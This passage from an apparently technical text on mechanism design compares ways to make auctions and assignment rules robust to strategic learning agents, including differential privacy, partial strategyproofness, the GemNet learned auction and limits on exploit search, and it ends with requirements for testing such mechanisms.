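*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* adds a second mechanism, which runs with a small probability and whose only purpose is to elicit the participants' information. Suppose any false report loses at least 0.1 in the second mechanism and gains at most 0.01 in the first. Running the second mechanism one time in 11 then makes truth-telling exactly optimal. The strictly truthful randomised auctions for learning agents work in much the same way. A related paper, *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010), achieves exact truthfulness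 when values are private, while reducing the designer's objective by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) takes another approach for cases where each participant needs a personal answer, such as a route from a navigation app. It introduces joint differential privacy, which requires only that one person's report has little effect on what everyone else receives. A driver's own route may still depend heavily on the destination she enters. If the app also gives each driver a nearly best route given everyone else's, she can gain only by changing the other routes, and she has little influence over those. Privacy alone wouldn't be enough, because an app could give bad routes to people who tell the truth. The guarantee holds in the worst case over all reports, and the possible gain shrinks toward zero as the number of drivers grows.

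### Truthful for those with clear preferences

A bound of 0.01 still leaves a gain that an optimizer might collect. Partial strategyproofness removes the gain completely for some participants. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, define it for mechanisms that assign objects such as school places without payments. They set a participant's utility for her last choice to 0 and pick a number $r$ between 0 and 1. A mechanism is $r$-partially strategyproof if truth-telling is a dominant strategy for everyone whose utilities satisfy

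$$u(b) \le r\,u(a) \quad \text{whenever she prefers } a \text{ to } b.$$

Their example is the probabilistic serial mechanism, which treats each object as a cake. All participants eat at the same speed, each from her favourite remaining cake, until each has eaten the equivalent of one whole cake. The share of a cake that someone eats is her probability of getting that object. Suppose Ana ranks the objects a, b, c, while the other two participants rank them b, a, c and b, c, a. If Ana reports her true ranking, she gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she reports b, a, c instead, she gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6.

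Let a be worth 1 to her and b be worth $x$. Telling the truth gives her 0.75 and lying gives her $0.5 + x/3$, so she gains from lying only if $x$ is above 3/4. She gains 0.05 by lying at $x = 0.9$ and loses 0.08 at $x = 0.5$. Mennle and Seuken show that 3/4 is the exact limit under this mechanism for any three participants and three single objects, whatever the reports.

An $\varepsilon$-approximately strategyproof mechanism instead caps the gain for everyone, whatever their utilities. Mennle and Seuken prove that partial strategyproofness implies such a cap, with

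$$\varepsilon \le \sum_{k=1}^{m} (1 - r^k)$$

for $m$ objects. With three objects and $r = 0.99$, the cap is 0.06. With $r = 3/4$ it is 1.27, which says nothing about utilities between 0 and 1, so the formula is useful only when $r$ is close to 1.

A small bound on the gain from misreporting does not imply that few participants can gain. Suppose a mechanism gives each participant a fixed object 99% of the time and the object they ranked last the other 1%. Nobody can gain more than 0.01, but everybody gains something by ranking their favourite last. People might not bother to do this, but a learning agent would probably discover it given enough rounds. Mechanisms with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore differ in how many participants have any reason to search.

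The measure also separates two versions of the Boston mechanism. In the adaptive version, rejected students skip full schools and apply to the one they most prefer among those with places left. With four students, four places and a single random lottery for priority, Mennle and Seuken find $r = 1/3$ for the adaptive version and 0 for the ordinary one. The probabilistic serial mechanism reaches 1/2 at that size, and its $r$ approaches 1 as the number of copies of each object grows.

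Searching over other people's reports can't break this guarantee, but changing the participant's own utilities can. If somebody offers Ana a side payment for taking b, and this raises $x$ from 0.5 to 0.9, lying becomes profitable. The designer usually can't observe these utilities. The definition also covers only one report per person, so it doesn't rule out gains from extra accounts.

### Learned auctions that are truthful by construction

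RegretNet penalises gains from misreporting during training, but the seller must still estimate how much gain remains. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) removes the need for that estimate. For each bidder, a neural network takes only the other bidders' bids as input and produces a menu of bundles with prices. The auction then gives the bidder the best option for him according to his own bid. A false bid can't change his menu, so it can only make the auction pick a worse option from it.

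Two bidders may pick the same item. Reducing their shares to fit the supply would break the guarantee, because one bidder's share would then depend on the other's choice, which depends on a menu that the first bidder's bid helped to set. Wang and colleagues penalise such conflicts in training and remove the remaining ones afterwards by raising prices. At each point on a grid of bids, an integer program finds the smallest price changes that make every bidder prefer an option compatible with the others' choices, while leaving a margin between the best option and the next best. The network's output can change only slightly between neighbouring grid points, so the margin ensures that the choices stay compatible for all bids in between.

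The table compares revenue from truthful bids, with all values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. AMenuNet is an earlier learned auction that is also exactly truthful, but its rules must come from a restricted family.

| Bidders × items | GemNet | AMenuNet | Better of RegretNet and RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.908 |
| 2 × 5 | 2.310 | 2.277 | 2.437 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.675 | 1.632 | 1.681 |
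| 3 × 5 | 3.124 | 2.801 | 2.651 |

Exact truthfulness appears to cost at most about 5% of revenue here, and in the largest auction GemNet earns more revenue than the manipulable mechanisms. (For the smallest auction, the text of *GemNet* gives 0.898 instead of 0.878.) The true cost may be smaller, because the figures in the last column assume that bidders tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. Wang and colleagues warn that the real gains from misreporting in those auctions may be higher than measured, and You and colleagues later found that they often are.

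Computation is a bigger obstacle than revenue. For two bidders and two items, the grid has 10,000 points per bidder and requires solving 10,000 integer programs. Each takes 9,771 seconds on average, so solving them one after another would take about three years. Shortcuts reduce this to 3,527 programs of about one second each, or roughly an hour. But the number of programs grows exponentially with bidders and items, and adding a third bidder on the same grid would raise it to 100 million before any shortcuts.

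GemNet also handles only bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values or who want just one item. *BundleFlow* (2025) learns menus for bidders with arbitrary values for bundles, but finds that extending them to several such bidders with GemNet's price adjustment would need an excessively large grid. Another route is to train the auction first and certify it afterwards. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that verification takes 21 to 100 minutes for ten of its auctions.

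Even exact truthfulness only rules out gains from misreporting within a single auction where each bidder has one account. Each bidder's menu depends on the other bids, so someone who controls two accounts could bid low with one to get better prices for the other. If the seller retrains the network on recent bids, bidders can also influence later menus.

### Making the search harder

Many designers have no bound that holds in every case, so they try to make exploits harder to find instead. Each of these measures removes something the search needs, but an agent can often get it back.

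A limit on attempts slows search by repetition. If an account may bid ten times a day, blind sampling takes about 100 days to find a one-in-1,000 exploit. An agent with 100 accounts needs about a day, and agents that run the same software can pool their results. Simulation avoids the limit altogether. Holliday and colleagues trained networks on generated elections, and the networks then needed only one ballot in each new election.

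A seller can remove some feedback by keeping rival bids secret, but a bidder still has to learn whether he won and what he pays. If the rival's bid stays fixed, he can use this to find the lowest winning bid quickly. A second account can give him more feedback, because he can place a known bid from one account and test against it with the other.

Noise can protect a mechanism by hiding the gain from manipulation or by reducing it. Random variation in payoffs only hides the gain, and an agent can still detect it by averaging, though doubling the noise makes this take four times as long. Differential privacy randomizes the choice of outcome, which makes the gain itself smaller, so averaging can't restore it. To gain more, the agent has to combine more reports.

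Reusche and Della Penna (2021), in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, tried the second kind of noise on RegretNet. They trained a new auction on each set of bids and added noise to the training steps. With five bidders and three items, the largest gain for one bidder was 0.337 without noise, 0.346 with a little noise, 0.151 with more and 0.198 with the most. The lowest revenue fell from 1.993 to 1.191. They call these results preliminary and have no proven bound for these settings. Their test trains a separate auction for each misreport, so some of the measured gain may come from random variation between training runs.

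An entry cost removes free attempts. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and one attempt in 1,000 earns 100. A blind search loses 0.9 per attempt on average. But if the agent can reuse an exploit after finding it, it spends about 1,000 on the search and breaks even after ten uses. If it can inspect a situation before paying, it enters only when it expects to win. A cost is much more effective when combined with a limit on the gain from misreporting that holds in every situation. If no misreport can gain more than 0.01, a cost of 0.02 per misreport deters all of them, at any profile and over any number of rounds. The cost has to apply to each misreport, because an agent can spread a one-off cost over many uses, and only to misreports, because a fee that truthful participants also pay gives no reason to prefer the truth.

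Limits on how far a policy may move stop an agent from making rare situations common. Carey's top-share rule and the chi-squared penalty on visit counts both do this, as long as the reference policy stays fixed. If the developer instead measures each update against the previous policy, the allowed changes multiply. For example, if each update may at most double the probability of any behaviour, ten updates can raise a one-in-1,000 behaviour to near certainty, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

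### What a test has to include

A test supports a claim about a deployed optimizer only if the tester's search is at least as strong as the optimizer's. The tester needs at least as much computing power, as many attempts and as much information about the rule and the other participants. One large search isn't enough. In a comparison by You and colleagues, the search settings that exposed one auction missed most of the gains in another. The tester should therefore run several kinds of search and report the largest gain found as a lower bound on the possible gain.

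The tester also needs the agent's freedom to choose situations. If the agent will be able to skip auctions, open accounts, influence its rivals or keep training, she must be able to do so too, and the other learning agents must be free to respond. If she draws profiles from a fixed distribution and searches only for the best report at each one, she is testing against a weaker opponent than the agent, however many profiles she draws.

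The length of the test also matters. For the lone bidder whose seller resets the reserve every month from his past bids, a test of single auctions finds zero gain, because the reserve is fixed within each one. A tester who halves every bid for two months also finds no net gain, because the first month's loss of 1/8 per auction cancels the second month's gain. Over a year, halving every bid earns an average of 0.104 more per auction than the 0.125 that truthful bidding earns.
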